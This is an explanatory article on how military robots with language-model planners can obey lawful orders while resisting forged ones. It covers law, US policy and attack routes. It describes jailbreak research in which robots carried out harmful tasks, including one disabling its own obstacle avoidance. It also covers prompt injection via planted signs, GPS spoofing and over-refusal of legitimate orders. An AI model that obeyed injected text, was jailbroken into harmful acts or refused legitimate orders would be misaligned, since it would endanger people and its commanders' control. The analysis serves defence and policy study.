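# Obeying lawful orders while refusing manipulated ones in military robots

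## What does it mean to obey lawful orders and refuse manipulated ones?

Military robots are uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and boats that armed forces use to scout, carry supplies, clear mines and attack. Like soldiers, they act on orders. An armed force that sends them into battle wants them to carry out their own commanders' lawful orders and to be impossible for an enemy to trick or take over. In AI safety, the commanders are called the robot's *principals*, the people or bodies whose instructions a system should follow, within set limits.

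The two aims can conflict. A robot that resists false orders has to reject some messages, and it will sometimes reject a real order by mistake, perhaps an order to stop. The central question is whether making a robot resist its enemies also makes it resist its overseers.

A *lawful order* breaks no law and comes from someone with the authority to give it. A *manipulated order* is one that an enemy has forged, altered or planted, or a genuine order whose meaning an enemy has distorted. The two are not opposites, and treating them that way causes a lot of confusion.

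### From the joystick to the spoken order

Most drones are still steered remotely by a trained person watching a video feed. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026) reports that each drone needs at least one operator, who must direct it constantly in all but the most basic tasks. An enemy can jam or seize the link, but nothing on board interprets an order. The drone turns left when the operator moves the stick left.

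Engineers make a pre-programmed weapon's decisions before launch. They might program it to fly a certain route, attack a radar that transmits on a certain frequency, and abort if it leaves a certain area. New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones* likens such mission plans to elaborate if-then-else flowcharts. Drone light shows typically work the same way, with routes fixed in advance and a central controller (DroneDJ, 2026). A pre-programmed weapon can still hit the wrong thing or abort when its commander wanted it to continue, but an investigator can trace either outcome to a condition that somebody wrote down.

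That stops being true once a language model does the planning. A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that produces text in response to text; many now take in images and sound as well. The *planner* is the part of a robot, often such a model, that turns instructions and observations into proposed actions. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics*, a survey of attacks and defences by Huang, V B and colleagues (2026), describes this process as a loop. The model receives a goal in ordinary words and a description of the surroundings from the robot's sensors, then breaks the goal into steps. A translation module converts the steps into commands the hardware can execute. The motors act, the sensors register the result, and the model revises its plan.

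Commanders gain flexibility when they can give orders in ordinary language. In New Atlas's example, a commander can say "find the red vehicle" instead of typing "move forward 10 meters". The software works out how to do this and sends other drones as scouts if the vehicle is out of sight. The drawback is that nobody wrote a rule linking the sentence to the action. Huang and colleagues cite research in which a robot could behave differently when told "Pick up the red ball from the table" rather than "Grab the red ball off the table", although language models cope well with such rewording when they only have to produce text. Context also matters, since "move forward" is a safe command in an open field and a catastrophic one at a cliff edge.

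Planners of this sort can also refuse, because developers train language models to decline some requests. Holland Michel's *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons* extends the idea from a chatbot that will not explain how to make mustard gas to a weapon that does not comply with "destroy that target" because many civilians are close by. Holland Michel defines refusal as rejecting or departing from an instruction in order to keep to a higher goal. A broader definition is more useful when orders may also be forged, so here *refusal* means a system's declining to carry out an instruction for any reason, such as a bad signature, an illegal target or confusion. The system's actions must also match its refusal. Huang and colleagues describe a weakness in which a model turns down a command in words but still produces the executable plan for it.

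### A fleet under plain-English command

On 13 January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office in Silicon Valley, opened a contest with up to $100 million in prizes for an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator". Its announcement, *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), describes a layer of software that turns a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into actions by a whole fleet of machines. According to DroneDJ, the contest has five phases, starting with software alone and ending with live demonstrations that run from "launch to termination".

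The guidance for bidders, which Breaking Defense quotes, includes sample orders. One is "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left", which is close to a joystick command. Another is to hold position and save battery "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo", which leaves something on the robots' side to judge what counts as a threat. The guidance also requires the software to work when the radio link comes and goes, and to show operators accurately how much contact they have, "preventing false assumptions of control".

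Scout AI, a Californian company founded in 2024, has publicly demonstrated such a product. A commander states an objective, and a model called Fury writes a mission plan and submits it for approval (Scout AI, 2026). Once the plan is approved, Fury assigns tasks to a ground vehicle and several drones in natural language, changes the plan as the situation changes, and finally assesses the damage. This is the company's own account of one filmed run, and it gives no failure rate. There are few independent figures on how well systems of this kind understand orders. The Pentagon announced on 19 November 2026 that its own programme had advanced, but the results will become public only when the challenge is complete, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026).

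How much the language model decides varies from one system to the next. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) cites unnamed people familiar with the contest, who said that OpenAI's technology would only convert spoken commands into digital instructions and would have no part in operating the swarm, weapons integration or targeting authority. But a model that only translates still determines which order the drones receive, so the restriction protects less than it appears to. Primordial Labs, whose Anura software lets soldiers talk to small drones, told Military Times (2025) that it used no language model. The company has since agreed with General Dynamics Land Systems to explore natural-language control of combat vehicles, according to an October report by Singsit (2026), *GDLS and Primordial Labs partner on natural language vehicle control*.

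### Genuine or forged, lawful or unlawful

Any order that reaches such a robot raises two separate questions. Did it really come, unaltered, from someone entitled to command the robot? And would carrying it out break the law? Together they make four cases. (The columns below concern content alone, because a forged order lacks a proper sender and so can never be a lawful order in the full sense.)

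| | Content breaks no law | Content breaks the law |
|---|---|---|
| **Genuine** | A commander tells a ground robot to fire on an enemy mortar team in an empty field. The robot should do it. | The same commander tells the robot to fire on soldiers who have surrendered. The robot should not do it. |
| **Forged** | An enemy imitates the commander and tells the robot to leave the bridge it is guarding and return to base. The robot should stay. | An enemy imitates the commander and tells the robot to fire on a marked ambulance. The robot should not do it. |

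In the bridge example, the forged order sends the robot back to base. Driving there breaks no law, so even a planner that understood the law of war very well would have no legal reason to refuse, and the enemy would cross. *Authentication* stops the forgery by checking who sent a message and that nobody has altered it, usually with a digital signature. *Authorisation* means checking that an action falls within what the sender has ordered and is entitled to order. A lieutenant, for example, may have the right to send a robot scouting but not to order a strike.

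Neither check would save the surrendering soldiers, because the commander is real, the signature is valid and the robot is under that commander's authority. The order is illegal because of its target, and detecting that requires facts about the world, such as whether the men have their hands up or whether a vehicle carries a red cross. A human soldier who receives such an order has a legal duty to refuse it, whoever gave it. A robot can check whether an act is legal without knowing who ordered it, while authentication verifies only the sender. Refusing manipulation and refusing illegality are therefore different requirements, and a robot can fully meet either one while failing the other.

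Either check is enough for a robot to refuse the forged order to attack an ambulance, so that order is a poor test. If an engineer tests a robot only on forged commands to commit atrocities and it refuses them all, the engineer cannot tell whether it detected the forgery or only the atrocity, or how it would respond in the bridge case.

Two attacks on language models fit this scheme, though neither falls neatly into one category. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to do what its training or rules tell it to refuse. A typical one presents the forbidden request as part of a story or role-play. It targets the model's ability to recognize what is off limits, and it can come from a properly authenticated operator as easily as from an enemy. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025), a policy paper mostly about civilian machines, reports that researchers have shown this weakness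 carries over from language models to commercially available four-legged robots and driving assistants.

*Prompt injection* means planting instructions in material that a model reads, such as a sign, a document or a recording. It bypasses authentication because the planted text enters through the camera or microphone, not over the command link, where signatures are checked. The person who painted the sign is not a principal, but a planner that takes in orders and observations together cannot reliably tell them apart, so it may treat the text as an order. One common defense is a *gate*, a separate component that checks each proposed action and can block it, whatever led the planner to propose it.

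### The deceived commander

The table does not cover a harder case. Suppose an enemy plants false reports that a convoy of buses is carrying ammunition to the front, when the buses are actually carrying families. The commander believes the reports and orders a robot to destroy the convoy. The order is genuine, and the commander is entitled to give it. As the commander understands it, the robot will be attacking a military supply column, which the law allows. The order passes every check on the message even though the enemy chose the target.

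In the convoy case, the robot would do exactly what the commander intends, but the commander believes something false, and inspecting the order can't reveal that. This is different from a genuine order whose meaning has been distorted. If a commander says "find the red vehicle" and the enemy has painted a different vehicle red, the robot goes somewhere the commander never intended, because the order now describes the wrong vehicle.

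A robot close to the convoy might still notice what the commander cannot, if its cameras show children at the windows. But the commander and the robot often rely on the same sensors. Scout AI's Fury, for example, merges video and other data from its vehicles into the live picture that the commander works from, so an enemy who fools the cameras may fool both at once. Requiring the commander to approve the plan also gives little protection here, since a deceived commander would approve it in good faith. The Defense Innovation Unit quotes Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group, as saying that the human must always understand what the system is doing and why. A commander can fully meet that standard and still be wrong about the buses.

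The other limit is that a robot can also be tricked into refusing a lawful order. An enemy who knows that robots refuse to fire on families can put dolls in the windows of a real ammunition truck. When the robot's sensors and the commander's intelligence disagree, the robot is not necessarily right. The modest response is for it to report the mismatch and ask before firing, which works only if it has time and a working communication link.

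### Two ways of getting it wrong

A robot can wrongly obey an order or wrongly refuse one. Wrongly obeying could lead it to kill civilians, fire on its own side or abandon a bridge. If the order was genuine, the result could also be a war crime attributable to a commander. Orchestrator software increases the potential harm because one forged sentence could move a whole formation, whereas a hijacked joystick would have moved one drone.

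*Over-refusal* is the refusal of a legitimate request. In a chatbot it is mostly a nuisance, since the user rephrases or gives up and nothing else changes. A robot in combat cannot refuse without consequences. The infantry who asked for covering fire are still exposed, the incoming missile is still approaching, and the drone that refused to strike the target below it has a few minutes of battery left. Soldiers whose equipment fails them in this way are also likely to look for ways to switch the safeguard off.

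If a robot should refuse only a few of its orders, most of its refusals can be mistakes even when its check is accurate. Suppose, for illustration, that it should refuse 10 of every 10,000 orders, and that the check catches 99 per cent of those but wrongly stops 1 per cent of the rest. The check would block about 10 bad orders and about 100 good ones, so about ten out of eleven refusals would be mistakes.

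Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm each mistake does. Let *p* be the chance that the robot should refuse a given order, *A* the harm from wrongly obeying and *B* the harm from wrongly refusing. Refusing is the better choice when *pA* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *B*/(*A* + *B*). If wrongly opening fire is nine times as bad as wrongly holding fire, the robot should hold fire once the chance of a bad order passes one in ten. For an order to cease fire, wrongly refusing is usually the worse mistake. Obeying a forged order may lose an engagement, but refusing a genuine one means that the robot goes on killing after its commander has told it to stop. If wrongly refusing is nine times as bad, the robot should obey unless the chance of forgery passes nine in ten, so it should not use the same threshold for both orders.

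An enemy can also benefit from either error. Forging an order to attack requires a stolen key or an input designed to deceive the robot, but an enemy may be able to provoke a refusal just by painting a red cross on a target, or by jamming communications enough that real orders arrive garbled and fail their checks.

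## What do law and military policy require of orders and human control?

Armies have long had rules for subordinates who doubt an order, and those rules strongly favor obedience. A member of the US armed forces who willfully disobeys a superior officer's lawful command commits a crime under Article 90 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, and in wartime the maximum sentence is death. Australian law also starts from a duty to obey. Walker-Munro explains in *Autonomous systems, superior orders and manifest unlawfulness* that Australian soldiers must use "utmost exertions" to carry out orders given in operations against the enemy. Other orders require somewhat less effort, and soldiers may ignore an order unrelated to their professional duties, such as one to walk an officer's dog.

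Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, which sets the rules for American military trials, a court may infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, so soldiers are not expected to demand proof of legality before they obey. A soldier who disobeys such an order risks conviction, because if a judge later finds that the order was lawful, the soldier's sincere belief that it was not is generally no defense. The inference does not apply to a patently illegal order, such as an order to commit a crime.

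### Orders that a soldier must refuse

A *manifestly unlawful order* is one whose illegality would be plain to a person of ordinary sense. Courts mostly use the idea when a soldier on trial for a crime claims to have been following orders. Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, following orders is a defense unless the soldier knew the order was unlawful or "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. Lieutenant William Calley raised this defense after his platoon killed villagers at My Lai in 1968. On appeal, his lawyers argued for a more lenient test based on what a person of the "commonest understanding" would have known. The Court of Military Appeals upheld his conviction in 1973, reasoning that even the most ignorant soldier in Vietnam would have known that he could not kill those people.

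Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, approaches the question from the other side. Superior orders are no excuse for a crime unless three conditions all hold:

- the person was under a legal obligation to obey;
- the person did not know that the order was unlawful; and
- the order was not manifestly unlawful.

Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful, so in practice the defense can help only someone accused of a war crime. The United States has not joined the court, but its own test would usually produce the same result.

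Both tests depend on what the soldier knew or should have known. Suppose a deceived commander orders a gunner to destroy a convoy of buses, believing it is carrying ammunition. The gunner has a good defense for obeying after seeing only the same false reports, but not if children are visible at the windows, even though the order and the commander's sincerity are the same in both cases.

Most doubtful orders are less clear than either version of that case. Australian law, as Walker-Munro describes it, lets soldiers presume that an order is lawful if it shows no clear illegality and the officer who gave it was acting within their professional competence. If the order is ambiguous, the soldier must ask for clarification. If none comes, the soldier must act within the law of armed conflict, which includes refusing a vaguely worded order that plainly involves illegal conduct. A court would consider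 the soldier's rank and experience and whether there was an emergency. A soldier who refuses an order needs good reason to believe that it is unlawful, and moral disagreement is not enough.

In June 2025 Charli Carpenter and Geraldine Santoso of the University of Massachusetts Amherst surveyed 818 active-duty US troops. Only 9 per cent said they would obey any order, and about four in five understood that they had a duty to disobey illegal ones. These answers are somewhat reassuring, but they do not establish what soldiers would really do. The troops were answering a questionnaire with no superior waiting for them to act, and someone who accepts the duty in principle can still fail to recognize an illegal order.

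### Narrower rules and changed facts

A lawful order can also violate the *rules of engagement*, a command's directives on when, where and how its forces may use force. These rules must stay within the law, but they are often stricter for political or tactical reasons. In Afghanistan in 2009, for example, a directive from General Stanley McChrystal sharply limited air strikes on residential compounds. The law of war would have allowed some of those strikes, because fighters were shooting from the buildings and the expected harm to civilians was not excessive. McChrystal limited them because he judged that they were causing his forces to lose the war.

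A robot would have to treat rules of engagement differently from the law. If a lieutenant orders a strike that the rules forbid, the order exceeds the lieutenant's authority, even if the target is legal. A higher headquarters can change the rules overnight, and the robot should then follow the new ones, but no headquarters can authorize it to fire on soldiers who have surrendered. The rules of engagement therefore have to be editable, which means an enemy could also forge changes to them.

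The law also requires attackers to respond to what they learn after an order. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. It then adds that an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" in any of these circumstances:

- it becomes apparent that the target is not military;
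- it becomes apparent that the target has special protection, as a hospital does; or
- it becomes apparent that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross holds that customary law requires states to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend such an attack. Customary law binds states whether or not they have signed the protocol.

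The duty to suspend an attack covers cases that the rule on manifestly unlawful orders does not. An order to destroy an ammunition truck may be lawful when the commander gives it, but the attack may become unlawful ten minutes later, when a school bus pulls up alongside. A pilot who breaks off at that point has not defied anyone. The treaty wording names no rank, so the duty is not limited to the officers who planned the attack. The person closest to the bus is usually best placed to notice it, but when an uncrewed aircraft is closest, there may be nobody on the scene to do so.

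### What Directive 3000.09 requires of a weapon

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09), first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. It does not apply to unarmed robots, such as those that only scout or carry supplies, even if a forged order to one of them could cause harm.

The directive classifies weapons by whether an operator or the weapon itself selects the targets. A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only the individual targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. An *autonomous* weapon can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon could carry out the order "destroy those three tanks", but "destroy any tanks that cross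 the river" requires an autonomous one because it leaves the selection to the machine. A robot designed to carry out both kinds of order in ordinary language counts as an autonomous weapon, even if its commander only ever gives the first kind.

The US Defense Department's directive requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Exemptions include weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming materiel under an operator's supervision, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the reviews for urgent military need. War on the Rocks notes that, contrary to common belief, the directive does not ban any type of autonomous weapon.

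The central requirement of U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2023 text does not define "appropriate". To support this requirement, trained operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and the controls must show them the system's status. The Pentagon must also be able to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behavior.

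The 2012 and 2023 versions handle interference and lost communications differently:

| | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| **Human judgment** | "Appropriate levels" | Same phrase |
| **Outsiders** | Minimize failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties" | Guard against "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system" |
| **Lost communications** | A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform must not pick new targets when its link fails | No separate rule |

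The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic objected to the deletion of "loss of control". The objection seems weak for hijacking, because "interfering" with a weapon includes jamming it as well as taking control of it. The new text also requires anti-tamper mechanisms, cybersecurity, and testing against adversaries who adapt. For weapons that use AI, it requires resilience to spoofing. The deletion matters more when operators lose control of a weapon with no intruder involved. The rule on deactivation still covers that case, but only if the operators' signal can reach the weapon.

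The removal of the rule on lost communications is the more important change. If the radio link drops in the middle of an attack, nothing in the 2023 text requires the weapon to stop for that reason alone. The nearest provision requires a weapon to finish its attack within a time, an area and other constraints that match what its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator. A weapon with no link cannot get that input, so it must break off if it cannot stay within those limits, but it may otherwise carry on. The old ban on picking new targets partly survives, because a weapon designed to pick them when cut off now counts as autonomous and needs senior approval.

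The directive also requires testers to show, before a weapon is fielded, that the Pentagon can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behavior. The weapon must therefore be easy for its owners to alter but hard for outsiders, and the directive does not explain how to achieve both. Its definition of failure includes spoofing, decoys and degraded communications. It adds that minimizing failures does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets", so a weapon that avoids every mistake by holding fire would not meet the standard.

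It is unclear how closely programs follow these requirements. A congressional watchdog reported in October 2026 that the Pentagon's AI weapons and projects do not always adhere closely to its own AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The department also discloses little about which weapons have gone through the directive's reviews. After the 2023 revision, the Harvard clinic had the impression that the review requirement had never been used.

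### Did the Pentagon drop human judgment in 2026?

Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (March 2026) claimed that the Pentagon's January AI memo had "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgment. The memo's public text does not support this claim.

The Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, issued the six-page strategy memo on 9 January. The memo does not mention Directive 3000.09 or human judgment, and it repeals no rule about weapons. Its classified annex could contain a change, but the memo mentions the annex only in connection with special initiatives that the department wants to speed up.

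The memo could still weaken the requirement in other ways. Secretary Pete Hegseth tells the department to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and directs the chief digital and AI office to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the memo. He also sets up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not found in a statute. Directive 3000.09 is departmental policy, so on a plain reading the board could waive parts of it. Defense One (2026) reported that "responsible AI" was among the "blockers" the strategy sought to eliminate. The memo's own list of blockers is more mundane, but it includes test and evaluation, which is how anyone would find out whether a weapon leaves room for human judgment. Hegseth's instruction to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts is a separate matter, because it restricts what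 vendors may forbid and doesn't change how a commander must supervise a weapon.

Later events also count against the charge. On 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never before had a fixed revision cycle. Ordering an update would have had little point if the policy's core had already gone. In late July, Tan (2026) was still arguing about what the update should contain in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

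The deadline was 3 September, but no replacement appears to have become public by early December. The 2023 text therefore remains the best guide to American policy, though the Pentagon may have rewritten it or may be about to.

Under the White House memorandum, the update is meant to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". AI must also be controllable, which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. The memorandum does not use the phrase "human judgment". This standard is useful for a robot that has started to misbehave, but someone could meet it by watching a weapon and correcting it afterwards, without weighing each use of force beforehand. The Council on Foreign Relations observes that the memorandum places accountability for AI inside the military chain of command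 and not with external regulators.

A week after the signing, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth expressing concern about any revision that shortened testing or curtailed commanders' ability to exercise human judgment (Gallego, 2026). DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reports that he also raised the possibility that a foreign adversary could manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into harming allied troops or civilians, so that the host country would withdraw American access to its bases.

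### Judgment or control?

Most campaigners and many governments prefer a different standard, *meaningful human control*. This contested standard requires people to keep enough understanding of a weapon, and enough influence over it, to answer for its use. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, trace the idea to humanitarian advocacy for bans or for strict requirements that a human be involved in each decision. They found that no binding standards governed how states design, validate or deploy military AI.

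American officials have repeatedly objected to the word "control" in international meetings, according to the Harvard clinic. The United States has instead made "appropriate levels of human judgment" central to its position at the United Nations, according to CNAS's (2023) annotated copy of the directive. Human Rights Watch (2023) acknowledged that the phrase recognizes the value of human judgment but criticized the Pentagon for leaving it as ambiguous in 2023 as it had been in 2012.

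The Harvard clinic argues for the term "control" because it covers both the mental judgment and the physical act needed to prevent harm. A commander can exercise judgment just once, before launch. Suppose she studies a stretch of sea, satisfies herself that only enemy warships are there, and sends in an autonomous weapon that will hunt for two hours without a radio link. Her judgment may have been very good, but if a hospital ship enters the area after an hour, she can do nothing about it. On many accounts, she therefore lacks meaningful human control. Under other accounts, the launch would be acceptable if she had kept the area small enough and the time short enough for her original assessment to stay true.

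War on the Rocks defends the American wording by arguing that the phrase "in the loop" implies continuous human oversight, which even conventional weapons do not have. No one can recall an artillery shell, and the US military is preparing for a possible war in the Indo-Pacific in which it would lack reliable communications. This is a fair criticism of the phrase, but a less convincing defense of leaving "appropriate" undefined, because a shell does not choose what it hits. The longer a weapon searches on its own, the more a judgment made at launch depends on predicting what the weapon will encounter.

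Neither standard guarantees much if the human's part is a formality. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. Walker-Munro demands that soldiers have practical ways to check an autonomous system's reports, for example against satellite images or an observer on the ground. That would help the commander who has false intelligence about the buses, provided the enemy has not also fooled the second source.

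### Geneva and Washington in late 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its group of experts works by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. The phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in the group's working text is an attempt to settle the argument over wording. Human Rights Watch urged governments to strengthen the text at the March 2026 session. It calls the text a draft treaty, although the group's mandate leaves the legal form of the result open. The mandate ran up to a review conference due in November 2026, and no binding agreement is known to have resulted.

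In Washington, the Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed putting the human-judgment requirement into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes the committee's version of the annual defense authorization bill for 2027, which it finished on 10 June. The bill keeps "appropriate levels of human judgment" and goes on to specify what a weapon needs:

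- supervision by human operators, with enough monitoring data for them to do it;
- a method of intervening or terminating;
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control; and
- records of the data and logic behind each choice of target.

The bill would also write the directive's review process into statute, so that a board that can waive only non-statutory rules could not waive it. It would create a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses, and ban using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee still largely endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. For much of the testing, the bill relies on an office whose budget the Pentagon has asked Congress to cut by two-thirds.

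The House committee's version, approved on 5 June, directs the Pentagon to update its directive considering many of the same issues, but leaves it more discretion. The difference remained unresolved through the autumn. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include safeguards in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's November budget summary, *Defense, 2027*, cited the authorization act by its Senate bill number, which suggests that the act had not yet become law.

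### A refusal by a machine

The law of superior orders applies to people. A robot cannot commit the offense of disobedience or plead that it was following orders, so its refusal has no legal status of its own. The robot is equipment, and the directive defines failure as the inability to perform "as intended or designed". If its designers built it to stop when it sees a red cross, stopping is correct performance. If the same behavior emerges from a language model's training without anyone having specified it, it is a malfunction, even when the target is an ambulance.

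The directive requires one kind of refusal, when a weapon cannot keep its attack within the set limits. But those limits come from the commander's and operator's intentions. A commander who intends to kill soldiers who have surrendered can set a time and an area that fit the attack, and the rule will not require the weapon to break off. The directive relies on people to catch the crime. Those who authorize, direct or operate the weapon must obey the law of war, and lawyers must review the weapon before the Pentagon fields it. Whether the weapon should also check legality itself is disputed, and the directive neither requires nor forbids such a check.

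The soldier's standard also doesn't transfer easily to robots. Somebody would have to decide how strongly a robot should presume that orders are lawful, what camera evidence would make an order obviously unlawful, and what the robot should do when it needs clarification but its radio isn't working. The Senate bill requires ways for people to stop a weapon but, as Liang describes it, doesn't address whether a commander may override a weapon that has stopped itself.

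The hardest gap may be in Article 57, which requires attackers to suspend an attack when something "becomes apparent" but does not specify to whom. Suppose a drone's software correctly identifies children in the buses while no human is watching the feed. If the software's detection makes their presence apparent, a drone that cannot suspend its own attack puts its operators in breach of the law. If it does not, an army could avoid the duty to suspend by monitoring its attacks less, although the separate duty to do everything feasible to verify targets limits how far it could do so.

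## How can an enemy turn a robot against its commander's orders?

Orders reach a robot through a chain of equipment, software and people. An enemy can interfere at any point in that chain, and a safeguard at one point often does not protect the next. Some attacks replace the order, while others leave it intact and change what the robot's sensors register, how its software interprets the order, or what the commander knows when giving it.

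| Point of attack | What the enemy gains | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| **Radio link** | Cuts off the commander or sends false commands | Encryption, authentication and a planned response to silence |
| **Navigation and other sensors** | The robot follows a real order in the wrong place or against the wrong object | Independent sensors that check one another |
| **Language planner** | The planner proposes actions that no principal ordered | A gate outside the planner |
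| **Software and updates** | Hidden behavior that waits for a trigger | Checks on the origin of every component |
| **Other robots** | One captured machine misleads the team | Orders valid for one robot only, and keys that the force can cancel |
| **Commander's picture of events** | The commander gives the order that the enemy wants | A second, independent source |

### The radio link

The crudest attack is jamming, which drowns out the commander's signal with noise. This blocks the commander's orders, including an order to stop, but does not let the enemy give orders of its own. The robot then follows a fallback that its designers chose in advance, such as returning to base, circling or carrying on with the attack. An enemy who knows the fallback can trigger it at will.

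Attackers need an unprotected link or a stolen key to send their own commands to a robot. Encryption keeps them from reading the traffic, and authentication lets the robot reject forged commands, but neither protects the signal from jamming.

A robot whose language model runs on a distant server has a second link to protect. Huang and colleagues describe research in which an attacker intercepts the traffic between robot and server and can alter it in both directions. The attacker can falsify the outgoing sensor data, so that the model plans for a scene that does not exist, or change the commands coming back. In one example, the model tells a cleaning robot to stop, and the attacker changes the command to continue. Better training would not have helped, because the model's decision was already correct. The remedy is to authenticate this traffic as strictly as the commander's orders, or to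 run the model on board.

### Navigation and other sensors

Satellite navigation receivers calculate their position from the timing of faint signals. *Spoofing* means broadcasting counterfeit signals so that a receiver calculates the wrong position. This lets an enemy divert a drone without changing its orders. A drone ordered to hit a refinery still heads for the refinery's coordinates, but it ends up somewhere else.

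The most famous alleged case, which is still disputed, began in December 2011, when American operators lost control of an RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealth reconnaissance drone. Iran then displayed a largely intact one on television, and President Obama acknowledged that it was American and asked for it back. Iran's government said its cyberwarfare unit had taken control of the aircraft. An Iranian engineer told the *Christian Science Monitor* that the unit had jammed the control links, forcing the drone onto autopilot, and then fed it false GPS positions so that it landed in Iran as if at its home base in Afghanistan.

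American aeronautical engineers objected that the RQ-170 relied mainly on inertial navigation, not GPS. Inertial navigation tracks an aircraft's own accelerations and turns, so there is no outside signal to fake. The objection is strong but not decisive, because inertial errors grow during a long flight and many aircraft use GPS to correct them. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, attributed the loss to a problem with the aircraft. Iran clearly got the drone, but no public evidence shows whether it steered the drone down.

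Better-documented cases come from 2026, when Ukrainian drones attacking Russian oil facilities repeatedly strayed into NATO countries. *Ukrainian drones keep straying into Baltic and Finnish airspace* (Meduza, 2026) lists crashes in Lithuania, Latvia, Estonia and Finland from late March onward. One drone hit the smokestack of an Estonian power plant, and another struck an empty oil tank in Rezekne, Latvia, on 7 May. Latvia's defense minister and prime minister both resigned within a week. The incursions have continued, and at least four drones entered Baltic airspace on a single night in November, according to *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026).

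Ukrainian and Baltic officials mostly blame Russian electronic warfare for the drones straying into NATO territory. The Estonian military reported heavy Russian spoofing and jamming when a NATO jet shot down a drone over Estonia in May, according to DW. Whether Russia means to send the drones there is more contentious. Estonia's foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, said that it does, in Euromaidan Press' *Russia is “directing” Ukrainian drones into NATO territory, Estonian foreign minister says* (2026), and his Ukrainian counterpart said that Russia deliberately diverted the drones that entered Latvia on 7 May. But Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Baltic drone incidents and Russian narratives* attributes the drift to Russia's defensive jamming and spoofing, which sometimes send drones over the border unintentionally. This explanation needs fewer assumptions, because pushing a drone off course is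 much easier than choosing where it comes down, and an empty oil tank is an unlikely target.

A robot can resist spoofed satellite signals by comparing its satellite position with its inertial position and camera images of the ground, then turning back if they don't match. A geographic limit alone doesn't prevent the problem. US policy requires a weapon to complete its attack within a set area, but a drone with a spoofed receiver can leave that area while its software still calculates that it is inside.

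Attackers can also target cameras, microphones and laser rangefinders. Huang and colleagues cite work on false laser readings that create "ghost" obstacles, which an enemy might use to halt a robot. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks on models that turn images and instructions directly into movement. Patterns placed in the camera's view can disrupt these models, which may produce no readable plan for a person to inspect. Any automatic check also has to be fast, because a correct decision may be useless if it arrives too late.

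### Jailbroken planners

*Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) showed that jailbreaks can produce harmful actions as well as harmful text. The researchers tested a driving model from NVIDIA, a wheeled Clearpath Jackal robot with a GPT-4o planner, and Unitree's Go2, a commercial robot dog. They tried seven harmful tasks, such as colliding with a person, five times each on every system. The systems mostly refused plain requests. The driving model complied in 5 of 35 attempts, the Jackal in 1 and the Go2 in 3. When the researchers used an automated jailbreaking method, each system complied in all 35 attempts.

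The driving model only wrote plans in response to video clips, so no car moved. The Go2 physically carried out its tasks, even though the researchers could reach it only by voice. They also got it to switch off its own obstacle avoidance, which shows that a safeguard can't protect people from a manipulated planner if the planner can disable it.

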